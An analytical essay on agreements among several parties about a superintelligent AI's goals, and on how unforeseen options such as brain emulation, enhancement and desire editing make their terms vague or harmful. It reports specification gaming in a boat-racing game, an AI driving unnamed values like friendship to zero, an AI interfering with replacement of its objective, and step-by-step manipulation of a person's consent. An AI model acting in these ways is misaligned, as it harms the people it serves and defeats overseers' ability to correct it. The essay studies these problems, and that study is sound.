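# Agreements on an AI's goals, and the options nobody foresaw when they were made

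## What an agreement on an AI's goals contains, and what counts as an unforeseen option

A goal agreement is an agreement among several parties on what a powerful AI will pursue. These founding parties could be individuals, companies or states. The stakes are highest when the AI is superintelligent, meaning that it far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has yet made a goal agreement for such a system, so work on the subject relies on theory, invented cases and comparisons with contracts and constitutions.

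The parties to an agreement on an AI's goals choose its terms with certain possibilities in mind. The option set is all the courses of action or outcomes available at a given time, and a powerful AI would enlarge it. The AI might discover how to build minds that run on computers, or how to alter human bodies and brains so deeply that people disagree about whether the result is still human. Terms that suited everyone under the old option set may then work badly.

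### Why several parties would share one AI

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes two ways an AI that began with one master comes to have several. First, outsiders will want a share in such a powerful system. Second, the builders may disagree about how to use it, perhaps over questions they never discussed because they weren't confident of success or didn't understand how the system would turn out. Such a disagreement is a small case of the problem of unforeseen options, since the builders made their agreement before they knew what they would be able to do.

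Parties may also choose to share an AI. If whoever finishes first gets sole control, every team has a reason to hurry, and Critch and Krueger expect a system that incorporates the beliefs and values of several users to relieve some of that pressure. Sharing can also restrain a group that might accept some chance of catastrophe for a political cause, because a partner with no stake in the cause has reason to object. Critch and Krueger do not claim that shared control is always safer, because a larger committee may coordinate badly, its members may each leave safety to the others, and companies that govern an AI together may collude against the public.

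Two states that dislike each other's values can sign a treaty, but each must worry that the other will break it once strong enough. The research organisation Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, outlines a way around this. Parties willing to compromise could together design an AI whose goals are the compromise, then give it the power, including military power, to enforce those goals. Such an AI would have no separate interest in cheating. The proposal assumes that people can reliably give an AI the goals they intend, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge nobody yet knows how to do.

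An AI good enough to enforce the agreement would also be good at finding options its makers had not thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe an early, harmless case in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. OpenAI rewarded a learning system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system found that it could score well by circling the targets and never finishing the race. That option already existed in the game, but a much more capable AI could create new ones, and some may come quickly. Forethought considers it plausible that whole-brain emulation, which means running a particular person's brain as software, would follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In that case, soon after the founding parties got an AI that could enforce their agreement, there would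 be a kind of being that the agreement never mentioned.

### Four kinds of term

The most obvious thing to put in a goal agreement is fixed value content, meaning terms that describe the outcomes the AI must bring about or avoid. Examples include a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and a requirement that people continue to revere a particular religion. Such terms are easy to understand and check as long as their words still apply clearly to the world.

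Parties who cannot agree on outcomes may instead agree on weights. A party's utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is by that party's own values, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The AI multiplies each party's utility by that party's weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study agreements of this form, and they illustrate them with a cake that a robot must divide between Alice and Bob. Each of the two assigns a utility of 0 to getting no cake, 20 to half and 30 to the whole. If both have a weight of one half, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the robot splits it. Raise Alice's weight to three quarters, leaving Bob one quarter, and giving her everything scores 22.5 against 20 for the split. Bob goes without. (The switch comes when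 her weight passes two thirds.)

Weights are appealing because of their connection to Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no change could make one party better off by its own values without making another worse off. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Critch and Russell take as their starting point, shows that if the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, any Pareto-optimal policy for the AI maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Parties with shared beliefs who want a Pareto-optimal policy can therefore reduce their negotiation to a choice of weights. But the theorem assumes a fixed list of actions open to the AI, and the parties choose their weights by looking at what those weights will produce over the listed options. Alice and Bob can work out how a weight of three quarters affects the sharing of a cake,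 but not how it would affect the sharing of a good that neither of them has heard of.

A resource share settlement gives each party a share of resources to use according to its own values, including values it forms later. One party might receive the Earth and another the rest of the solar system, or each might receive half the energy and computing power that the AI can gather. The parties then only have to agree on who gets what and how to stop one from harming the other, even if they disagree about what is good.

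Finally, the parties can agree on a procedure for later decisions, such as a vote, a court, a standing council, or a set of stored minds that interpret the original terms. In the economics of incomplete contracts, the right to decide what an agreement leaves open is called residual control. Governments already work largely this way. Tirole (1999) points out in *Incomplete Contracts* that constitutions set up a legislature by distributing voting rights and powers over the agenda, and do not try to list which laws should follow from which circumstances. Writing a procedure requires the least foresight, but it also gives the parties the least assurance about the outcome, because they cannot know what the people or minds who apply it will decide.

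An actual goal agreement would probably mix all of these. It might give out shares of resources, forbid a few uses of them and refer every dispute to a council.

### Foreseen, left out, or never thought of

When an agreement on an AI's goals leads to an unwelcome outcome, the remedy depends on what the founding parties had in mind when they signed. It therefore matters whether the outcome was actually unforeseen, since people often use that word when they mean only that an outcome was unwelcome.

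Sometimes the parties considered a possibility and allowed for it in the terms they agreed to. Suppose one party judges that there is a one-in-twenty chance that mining the asteroids will ever be profitable, and gives up its claim to them in return for a larger share of the Earth. If mining then succeeds, that party has lost a bet it knowingly made. The same is true of a party that considered the possibility and put its chance at zero.

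In other cases the parties could foresee the possibility but left it out because writing it down would have cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, with no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten. Pea traders know about both risks, but they leave such things out because the full list would be endless and because a court can work out fairly well what both sides would have wanted.

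Tirole adds that parties may foresee something even if they are unable to describe it in advance. A company that pays a laboratory for an invention cannot specify the invention, since the purpose of the research is to find it. But both sides know that an invention may come and what it would be worth. They can therefore agree that the laboratory will offer a technique and that the company will either buy it at a set price or refuse it and pay nothing. If the two sides can bind themselves not to renegotiate afterwards, this contract works as well as one that describes the invention in full. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue more generally, in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, that parties who can forecast their possible payoffs and the probability of each may contract well without being able to describe the future events that produce them.

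The founding parties to an agreement may not need to know what new technology will turn up if they can say how much they stand to gain or lose from it. This is a serious challenge to the view that new technology must wreck an agreement. But in the hardest cases the parties cannot say how much they stand to gain or lose, because a party that has never thought about a certain kind of being has no settled view of how much it would value the existence of a billion of them.

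An unforeseen option in the strict sense is one that no founding party had in mind at signing. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, distinguish this from an event that someone has considered and given no chance. In their example, a person can buy an umbrella, save his money or invest it in Haiti. The umbrella is worth 5 to him if it rains and 6 if it does not; saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it does not. Investing is worth 10 whatever the weather, unless there is a revolution, in which case he loses 100. If he has never thought of a revolution, investing looks like a sure 10, so he invests. Then a friend remarks that there might or might not be a revolution, which contains no information about how likely one is. But if the remark leads him to put the chance at one in twenty, the investment is worth 9.5 minus 5, or 4.5,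 which is less than the umbrella is worth in any weather. Someone who had already considered a revolution and given it no chance would not change his choice on hearing the remark.

Dekel and colleagues add that people would often have thought of an unforeseen possibility if they had had more time. People may also realize that they have not thought of everything. Kochov (2018) models someone who expects surprises but cannot name them. Founding parties who expect surprises have a reason to include procedures for handling them in their agreement, even though they cannot list the cases in advance. How to represent all this formally is unsettled. Dekel and colleagues judged in 1998 that each existing model captured some aspect of the problem but that none was entirely successful.

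### Two parties who sign too early

An agreement might have two founding parties, T and W. T wants human life to continue in familiar forms, with families, ordinary bodies and recognisable communities. T is easily satisfied, and once it has enough resources to secure this, more add almost nothing to its utility. W wants as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it occurs, and values each additional unit of resources as highly as the one before.

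T and W agree that their AI will pursue "a flourishing humanity". When they sign, digital minds (minds that run on a computer, whether emulated humans or AI systems) do not exist, and neither party is considering them. They are thinking of cures for disease, better food, safer cities, and perhaps towns on Mars. Each of these raises wellbeing and leaves human life recognisable, so T and W can both read the clause as stating their own aim. Their agreement is sincere, and it works for the options they know about.

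Then the AI finds a way to make digital minds using few resources. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support a thousand equally happy digital minds. People dispute whether a digital mind could be happy at all, but W believes it could. By W's values, moving resources from humans to digital minds now makes those resources worth a thousand times as much. T thinks the move gains nothing and would be a disaster if humans were displaced. The parties had always differed on this, but they didn't have to notice when considering only the old options.

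Digital minds are an imperfect example of an unforeseen option. Writers have discussed emulated people for decades, so parties who signed an agreement today could well think of digital minds, and it would be their own fault if they left them out. Any example would have this flaw, because nobody can name an option that nobody has foreseen.

The agreement between T and W can fail in several ways. A word in it may lose its definite meaning. "Humanity" might, since Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would count as extinct if emulations survived the last biological human. A term may keep a clear meaning and still lead the AI to a result that neither party wanted. For instance, if the parties set a target for reported happiness, the AI might find it easiest to meet the target by making minds that do little except report happiness. A new option may greatly increase what one party gets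 at the other's expense, with every word of the agreement intact. One party may have made a concession based on a forecast about future technology that proves wrong. Finally, the new minds may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake, and would then have claims under an agreement they had no part in making.

### Why mistakes may be hard to correct

Parties to an ordinary treaty who discover such a mistake can reopen the treaty, leave it or let it lapse. Parties to a goal agreement might not be able to do so if the agreement leads to lock-in, a state in which goals, once set, are very likely to persist for a very long time. Forethought considers an important feature of the long-term future locked in at a given moment if there was real uncertainty about how it would turn out before that moment, and a much smaller range of possibilities remains likely afterwards.

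Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly claim that AGI would make extreme lock-in technologically feasible. Digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed statement of goals, or whole minds that understand them, with practically no loss. AI workers loyal to those goals could take over every job that now depends on people, who grow old, die and change their minds. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed an institution set up to pursue those goals, it could defend itself for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Finnveden et al. are fairly confident about storage and defence, but less confident that AI systems would keep their original goals as they learned new things. They argue that people could build such an institution, but do not predict that anyone will.

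The features that stop W from breaking the agreement would also stop T and W from correcting an error they both see. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and counts an inability to change goals as one way of losing it. By that definition, T and W could have lost control of an AI that does exactly what they agreed to.

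A locked-in institution could still allow a few sources of change that its founders approved in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, while resisting all others. At the other extreme, Forethought mentions the possibility that an institution could halt technological progress so that no dilemma ever arises that its founders had not already considered. T might hardly mind this, but W would lose most of what it had hoped to gain by signing.

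## Terms that no longer have a definite meaning

People learn what "death" means from cases in which several things happen at about the same time. The heart stops, the person stops thinking and feeling, her memories disappear and her body begins to decay. Nobody has to decide which of these makes it a death, because they happen together. People learn the word "person" in the same way, from beings that each have one human body, one mind and one life story.

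A new option can separate features that had always occurred together. Each party then has to extend the old term to a case it never covered, and will tend to go by the feature it cares about most. Neither can use past cases to prove the other wrong, because both interpretations give the right answer in all of them. Asking the parties what they meant when they signed may not help, since they may have had no view about such a case.

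The number of possible ways to extend a word grows quickly with the number of features involved. Suppose that being alive has three features: a living body, a running mind, and a surviving record of the person's memories and character. If all three have always been present or absent together, past usage settles two of the eight combinations and leaves six open. A party can answer yes or no to each of the six, so there are 64 ways to extend the word. Some of these are silly because they would count a living person as dead for gaining another feature. Excluding them leaves 18, and a fourth feature raises that number to 166.

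In the mid-twentieth century, mechanical ventilators separated two features of death by keeping hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors had to decide whether these patients were dead, and many countries eventually passed laws defining them as dead. Legislatures could choose a definition for those countries, but the parties to an agreement on an AI's goals may have nobody with that authority, and each party can see which definition would suit it.

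Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes a similar divergence in people's values. Some people think a life goes well if it contains a lot of pleasure, and others if the person gets what she wants. Both groups favour good health because it helps with either goal. But technology that let people pursue one of these goals directly would give the two groups less and less in common. A life built for pleasure might become uniform bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. So when T and W both welcomed cures for disease, that was weak evidence that they meant the same thing by "a flourishing humanity".

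### Scanning a dying person

Suppose T, which wants human life to stay recognisable, and W, which wants as much wellbeing as possible, also agree that the AI must "prevent human deaths". When they sign, the clause covers things like medicine and safer roads, and they have no reason to argue about it.

Years later the AI learns to scan a brain in enough detail to run an emulation of it, though the scan destroys the brain. A woman named Ruth has an incurable illness and about a month to live. Whether the AI should scan her depends on what counts as a death.

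| A human death happens when... | What the AI does for Ruth | Who favours this reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a human body stops living | It keeps her body alive for as long as it can and refuses the scan, which would kill her a month early | T |
| no running mind has the person's memories and character | It scans her while her brain is intact and runs the emulation | W |
| no record remains from which the person's mind could run | It scans her and stores the file, and never has to run it | Neither |
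| the person loses what she herself counts as survival | It asks her, and does as she says | Either might accept it as a compromise |

T thinks the scan would kill Ruth, and W thinks refusing it would let her die when the AI could have saved her. The AI can't stay neutral by waiting, because if it waits, Ruth dies on W's reading as well.

On W's reading, the AI also has a reason to scan healthy people, because bodies have accidents and an emulation with backups would be much harder to lose. W has a further reason to want this if digital minds need far fewer resources than humans do. T would see scanning everyone as killing the whole population in order to prevent deaths. On T's reading, though, the AI could switch off every emulation without breaking the clause, since no human body would die. W would regard that as a massacre.

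Neither party wants the AI to scan Ruth and leave her in storage. T would consider her dead, and W would get no wellbeing from a file that nobody runs. But past usage doesn't rule this reading out, and the AI would need the fewest resources to satisfy it.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lends support to W's reading. It tentatively suggests that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that emulation can "constitute survival", much as a person survives a coma and wakes up. It rejects the view of the philosopher John Searle, among others, who argued that running a program is never enough by itself to produce a mind. T doesn't need to agree with Searle. It can grant that the emulation is conscious and still insist that it is someone new, because a coma patient wakes up with the same brain and Ruth would not.

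Some of this dispute is about facts. If research showed that emulations feel nothing, W would have no more reason to want them and would probably give up its reading. But if research showed that they feel everything Ruth felt, T would not have to move, because T never based its reading on feelings. (A scan that left Ruth's brain intact would also raise the question of how to count copies of one mind.)

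T and W could have avoided the problem by defining death, if they had thought of emulation. Without thinking of it, they might still have defined death as something like "the permanent end of a person's biological life", adding "biological" just to sound thorough. The clause would have favoured T by accident, and W would have signed it without noticing what it was giving up.

### Enhancement in small steps

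The word "biological" can become unclear too. Suppose Ruth's illness slowly destroys her brain cells, and the AI can replace each one with an artificial cell that does the same job. She is obviously alive and human after the first replacement, and nobody, including Ruth, notices a difference after the next. If the AI replaces one per cent of her brain each month, none of the original will be left in a little over eight years.

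T called the scan a killing, so it now has to say whether the AI also killed Ruth by replacing her brain gradually. It could choose a cut-off, say half the brain, but nothing happens in month 50 that didn't happen in month 49. Or T could accept that Ruth survived, and so that a human mind can run on artificial parts. It must then explain why a scan that gave the same result in an afternoon would have killed her. T may have an answer, such as that her mind never stopped running during the gradual replacement. But that answer depends on an unbroken mental life, which T did not mention when it said that death was the end of a living body.

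Vague words do not usually ruin agreements. Many countries let people vote at 18, although nobody grows up overnight, and the rule works because everyone ages in the same way and at the same speed. It would be harder to draw a line around who counts as human, because people could enhance themselves in many different ways. One person might have artificial organs, another edited genes, and a third a lifespan of a thousand years or an intelligence far beyond any human's today. A limit on artificial tissue would count a person as human however much she had altered her genes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some people might stay basically human while others become biological "post-humans", and that others might upload themselves and then change into any of a million forms.

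Someone who accepts an enhancement that takes her past the cut-off might lose the clause's protection, or the AI might refuse her the enhancement because it would end a human life. T's members may also choose different enhancements and then disagree about who is human.

### Consent from someone whose desires can change

The seemingly reasonable compromise of asking Ruth what she counts as survival depends on her consent, and "consent" also combines several features. Someone who consents normally understands what she is agreeing to, is free to refuse, and acts on desires that nobody gave her to make her agree. Parents and advertisers shape what people want, but slowly and unreliably. An AI that could edit desires directly might get a sincere and well-informed yes from almost anyone.

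Suppose the agreement forbids the AI from altering anyone's mind without consent. Ruth is afraid of the scan and agrees to an edit that will reduce her fear. Once calmer, she agrees to another edit that makes her curious about living as software, and then she asks for the scan. Ruth consented to each step, but at the start she would have refused the whole series.

If the AI judges each step by the desires Ruth has at the time, it can lead her almost anywhere. Requiring her to approve of the end result before the first step would protect her from this, but it would also forbid some changes that people are glad of afterwards. For example, a student may come to love a subject she would once have refused to study. The step-by-step rule favors W, which wants more emulations, while requiring approval at the start favors T.

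A designed mind raises a harder problem because it has no earlier desires to consult. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, though the servitude might still be bad. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, but they do not trust consent, especially engineered consent, to protect an AI's interests. They also think that giving an AI specific motivations is not wrong in general. Their position therefore requires distinguishing between giving a mind its desires and engineering its consent. They add that if a mind would probably live in misery, people should not make it, whether or not it would endorse having been made. An AI could follow that rule without relying on consent, but it would have to know what counts as misery in a mind unlike any that has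 existed.

### Two hedonists who disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an agreement would leave a great deal open even if it replaced vague words with an exact theory such as hedonism, which says that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. They imagine two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. To agree on what the AI should build, the two must also agree on what pleasure is and on which sizes and types of brain or other physical structure produce it most efficiently. Even if both believe that the right computation is enough to produce a mind, they must still agree on which experiences are best.

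This causes little trouble for familiar pleasures, because people have similar brains and respond to food, music and friendship in roughly similar ways. But computers might support an enormous range of experiences that nobody has ever had. Some might be hard to discover, and others might be impossible for a person to have without ceasing to be who she is. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the choices that a moral theory leaves open in this way "free parameters". They doubt that shared human preferences could lead two people to the same choice from such a large range.

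Suppose two members of W, Ivy and Noor, are both hedonists. The AI finds two new kinds of experience, A and B, which take the same resources to produce. Ivy rates A at 10 and B at 1, and Noor rates them the other way round. If the AI makes only A, Ivy gets everything she hoped for, but Noor gets a tenth of what she hoped for. If Noor had rated A at 9, she would have lost only a tenth. The disagreement matters much more if the value of the future depends heavily on getting the details right. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that it does. They argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

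The argument also depends on moral antirealism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think or want. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on a version called subjectivism, which ties what is good to a person's own preferences, perhaps as they would be after long reflection. If subjectivism is true, Ivy and Noor each start from their own intuitions, reflect in the way they prefer, and have to decide how much weight to give to intuition and how much to a simple theory. No fact about A and B would bring them to the same answer, even if neither made a mistake.

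Even if antirealism is true, part of the dispute can be about facts rather than preferences. If Ivy and Noor want exactly the same experience, whether a certain computer produces it is a question about consciousness that evidence might answer. They could still disagree about how good the experience is.

A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts, would say that either Ivy or Noor is wrong about A and B. On one realist view, the goodness of an experience is a property that the person having it can notice directly, and noticing it makes her more likely to believe the experience is good. Ivy and Noor could then try both experiences and come to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this view but think nobody should be confident in it. It also wouldn't help Ivy and Noor agree about any experience that Ivy could have only by becoming someone else.

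The agreement might also fail even if realism gives the term a definite meaning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, if realism is true, the correct moral view would strike most people as strange. People might learn the truth and not care, or avoid learning it because they would feel obliged to act on it. If the AI proves to Ivy that the best use of the galaxy is an experience she finds repellent, she may accept the proof and still say she never agreed to that use.

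### How AI models read the principles written for them

AI developers already write model specifications, which are documents that set out how they want their AI models to behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which these documents give poor guidance.

The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs from it. For each pair, AI models wrote requests that a user might make in which a good answer would have to trade one value off against the other. Some requests were written as if the user already strongly favored one of the values. After discarding failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

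Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests. On more than 70,000, most models' answers diverged substantially.

These rates do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the requests to be hard. Disagreement among the twelve models also does not prove that any document is vague, since different companies trained them to follow different principles. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three models from different companies as judges. A majority of the judges found a problem with all five answers for 1.1% of a random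 sample of requests, and for 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. When five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the specification, and the researchers did find principles that contradict each other.

The judges also disagreed about what the specification meant. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and the three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home science course that would leave out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Most science courses that say nothing false also leave out nothing important, but this parent asked for one that would do only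 the first.

So readers can disagree about written principles even when everyone understands the situation. But the researchers built their requests from values that models already express, so the study can't show how anyone would apply a principle to something that does not yet exist. The twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may read a text more consistently. That would make the AI's behaviour easier to predict, but it would not show that T and W had meant the same thing by "death", and they would still have to decide whose reading counts.

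### Genetic resources without the material

Countries have had a similar dispute over the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty in force since 1993. Under it, those who profit from genetic resources should share the benefits with the countries and communities that conserve them. El Espectador's *COP17* explains that the rules that followed were based on physical material. A company that wanted to study an Amazonian plant often needed permission to collect it, and would agree with the government on how to share any profits.

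At the time, anyone who wanted to use a plant's genes usually needed a piece of the plant. Researchers can now sequence its DNA once and put the result in an online database, where others can use it without the plant. If "genetic resource" means the material, a company that downloads the sequence has used none and owes nothing. If it means the information that made the material valuable, the company owes as much as one that collected the plant. Companies that use the databases had an obvious reason to prefer the first reading, as did countries rich in wildlife to prefer the second.

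Scientists had been sequencing DNA since the 1970s, so sequence data was not strictly an unforeseen option, but cheap sequencing and huge free databases came later. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports that countries began to discuss the problem in 2016 and agreed in 2022 that users of sequence data should share the benefits. In 2024 they agreed to set up the Cali Fund, which began work the next year. They invited large companies in industries that use the data to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, instead of trying to trace each sequence back to a country. Tracing would have been hard, since only 16% of sequences in the main databases list a country of origin.

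This let the countries avoid settling what "genetic resources" had meant all along. But the term they used instead, "digital sequence information", has no agreed definition either. According to Licks Attorneys' *Digital Sequence Information, Benefit-sharing, And IP* (2026), people usually take it to mean DNA and similar sequences, while negotiators often discuss whether to include proteins and other biological data. The countries met again in Armenia in October 2026. The president's draft decision for that meeting, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and asked governments and others for their views on what "direct and indirect use" of the data means.

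Supporters had expected the fund to raise about $1 billion a year, but by 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588, from five small companies. Unclear terms are only part of the reason for the shortfall. Kreiken, an adviser to the Dutch delegation, notes in *Terugblik CGN-deelname aan VN-biodiversiteitstop (COP17)* that payments are voluntary, that companies are waiting for more legal certainty, and that in some industries the suggested payments are out of proportion to how much sequence data companies use. The countries adopted a decision in Armenia but postponed many of the important questions until their next meeting, in 2028, twelve years after they first took up the subject.

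## Terms that still apply but now lead to the wrong result

A customer who asks a travel agent for the cheapest flight to Sydney is usually happy with the trip she gets. Every flight she knows about takes roughly a day, so she only needs to compare prices. If the agent finds a cheaper ticket that takes four days and makes nine stops, her instruction is still clear, but it now leads to a trip she would never have chosen.

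Her instruction was a good guide to what she wanted only among the flights she knew about. The terms of an agreement on an AI's goals have the same limit. When a new option turns up, a clear term can fail because a measure no longer matches what it was meant to measure, because nobody wrote down something that everyone took for granted, or because a ranking of familiar goods can't be reliably extended to a new one.

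### Measures, omissions and new goods

Parties often choose a measure because they can't easily observe what they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a university department that counts published papers as a stand-in for good research. At first the research improves. Then the staff stop caring whether a paper is significant or original, and they publish a great many variations of the same one.

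T, the party that wants human life to stay recognisable, could make a similar mistake. Suppose it measures the health of family life by how many evenings parents and children spend together. This is a fair measure for ordinary families, since people who dislike each other tend to go out. If the AI then learns to alter children so that they never want to leave home, the number of evenings together will rise, and the term "evening" will still clearly apply, but T will be appalled by the result.

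Omissions can do as much damage as bad measures. A user might tell an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks whether the agent may use any profitable website, or whether the instruction has unstated limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would like AI systems to fill such gaps as people do, with the help of law and culture. But law and culture developed around familiar dealings such as the sale of peas, and no court has had to decide whether an AI may take away people's wish to have friends.

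A new good causes trouble even for a party that has stated all its preferences about existing goods. T may be able to rank health, wealth, friendship and privacy in great detail, but the AI might then find a way for two people to share their thoughts. The AI could treat this as a deeper kind of friendship, which T would prize, or as the end of privacy, which T would dread, and either interpretation would fit everything T has said.

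### What happens to the things nobody named

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem of omissions mathematically. The model describes the world as a list of numerical attributes. A person's utility depends on all of them and increases with each, but the objective she gives the AI includes only some. Resources are limited, every attribute uses some, and each attribute has a floor, its lowest possible level. The AI keeps changing the world to increase the stated objective.

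If this process settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute. That would raise the AI's score, so the process would not have finished.

Suppose two countries share an AI. One is devout and wants more worship, the other wants more scientific research, and both want people to have friends. The devout country's utility is worship plus friendship, and the scientific country's is research plus friendship. Each attribute has a score of zero or more, and because people's time and energy are limited, the squares of the three scores can add up to at most 600. Each further point in an attribute therefore uses up more of that limit than the last. The countries had argued only about worship and research, so they told the AI to maximise the sum of those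 two scores.

| | Worship | Research | Friendship | Each country's utility | The AI's objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At signing | 8 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| After the AI uses the spare resources | 13.1 | 13.1 | 16 | 29.1 | 26.2 |
| After friendship falls by half | 16.4 | 16.4 | 8 | 24.4 | 32.7 |
| When the AI can score no higher | 17.3 | 17.3 | 0 | 17.3 | 34.6 |
| Best outcome for the two countries together | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

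When the countries signed, people would go on seeing their friends whatever any government did. Friendship stayed at 16 in every option the countries knew about, so leaving it out didn't change how they ranked those options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that a suitable objective can ignore unnamed attributes and still give exactly the right answer, as long as those attributes stay constant. In the example, the countries gain while the AI is using spare resources. Then it discovers a treatment that stops people from feeling lonely, and the time they spent with friends can go to prayer and laboratory work. From then on, the AI's score rises while both countries lose. The AI would never choose the outcome that is best for them, because that outcome scores only 20.

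Driving an unnamed attribute to its floor can still raise utility. If the countries had started with scores of 5, 5 and 10, each would have had a utility of 15, and the final 17.3 would have been an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which true utility is certain to fall. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute brings less and less utility for the resources it takes. Second, at least one unnamed attribute must have a low enough floor. If the first condition holds, then for any level of utility, however bad, there is a floor low enough that the AI will push utility below that level.

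Neth argues that the first condition is too weak because it doesn't show that anyone will lose, since the floors may be high enough to prevent it. Neth also argues that it is too strong because it can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, and a poor objective can do harm even with such a limit. Neth proposes a simpler condition, that some unnamed attribute is now above its floor and that every possible outcome with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. The two countries meet this condition, because with no friendship their utilities can add up to at most 34.6, compared with 48 when they signed.

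This version requires only that outcomes can be ranked as better or worse, not an exact scale of utility. But it describes only where the AI ends up, not how fast it gets there. Both versions also assume that every attribute competes for resources. If people with friends did better research, the AI would have a reason to protect friendship, at least until it found another way to improve the research.

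One remedy is to require the AI to leave unchanged everything its objective doesn't name, which would restore the conditions under which the objective worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when nobody has a list of the things to protect. Another remedy is to replace the objective at regular intervals, naming whatever matters most at the time. In their model, this reliably helps if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and doesn't interfere with the replacement. If the AI might destroy a lot of something unnamed for a tiny gain, replacing the objective is no longer sure to help, and the only plan sure to avoid a loss is to switch the AI off immediately.

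Neth objects that choosing each new objective would require people to measure the things they left out because they couldn't measure them. People could more easily stop the AI when life seems to be getting worse, but they don't always notice when it is. In the two countries, those who have had the treatment don't feel lonely and may have no complaint.

### Interests that every party shares

Both countries want friendship, so each point of it counts twice, making it the largest item in the best outcome. It is also the only thing their agreement left out. Such an omission may be typical of agreements between several parties, though this claim is based on reasoning about how people negotiate rather than on experiments.

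Negotiators ask for a clause when they fear what will happen without it. The devout country insisted on worship because it expected the scientific country to neglect it, and the scientific country had the same worry about research. Neither had reason to think the other would abolish friendship. Neth suggests picturing the attributes themselves as bargainers who divide up resources, with the unnamed ones absent. In a real negotiation, the attributes that get named are the ones some party thinks it must defend from another.

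Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several other reasons why contracts have gaps, some of them strategic. A party may notice a missing contingency and keep quiet because raising it would reveal valuable information. But neither country gains from a gap that leads to the loss of friendship, so that gap is more likely to be an oversight.

Having several parties can also help, because more people can spot what is missing. Shared interests are easy to include, since nobody will demand a concession in return. If each party listed what it wanted before seeing the others' lists, friendship would probably appear on every list. However, people would list only what they could imagine losing. Before anyone knew how to stop people from wanting friends, a requirement that they keep wanting them would have seemed strange.

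If the countries notice the mistake, they should find it easy to agree on a correction, because both are losing. Agreeing would be harder if the new option had helped one of them at the other's expense. Leaving out a shared interest is therefore most dangerous when nobody can change the agreement.

### Stating a preference about a life nobody has lived

Under a cautious agreement, each party might state in advance how much it would like or dislike radical enhancement of people's bodies or minds. The AI could then weigh these preferences against each other whenever it found a new kind of enhancement. But even an honest party could have nothing to base its stated preference on.

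In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) makes an argument of this kind about having a first child. On the standard account of rational choice, a person multiplies her estimate of how good each possible outcome would be by its probability, and picks the action with the highest total. If she is choosing by what her life would be like, she needs some idea of that. Paul compares someone deciding whether to have a first child to the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves, she doesn't know what it is like to see red or whether it will delight or frighten her, so Paul concludes that she cannot know how valuable seeing red will be.

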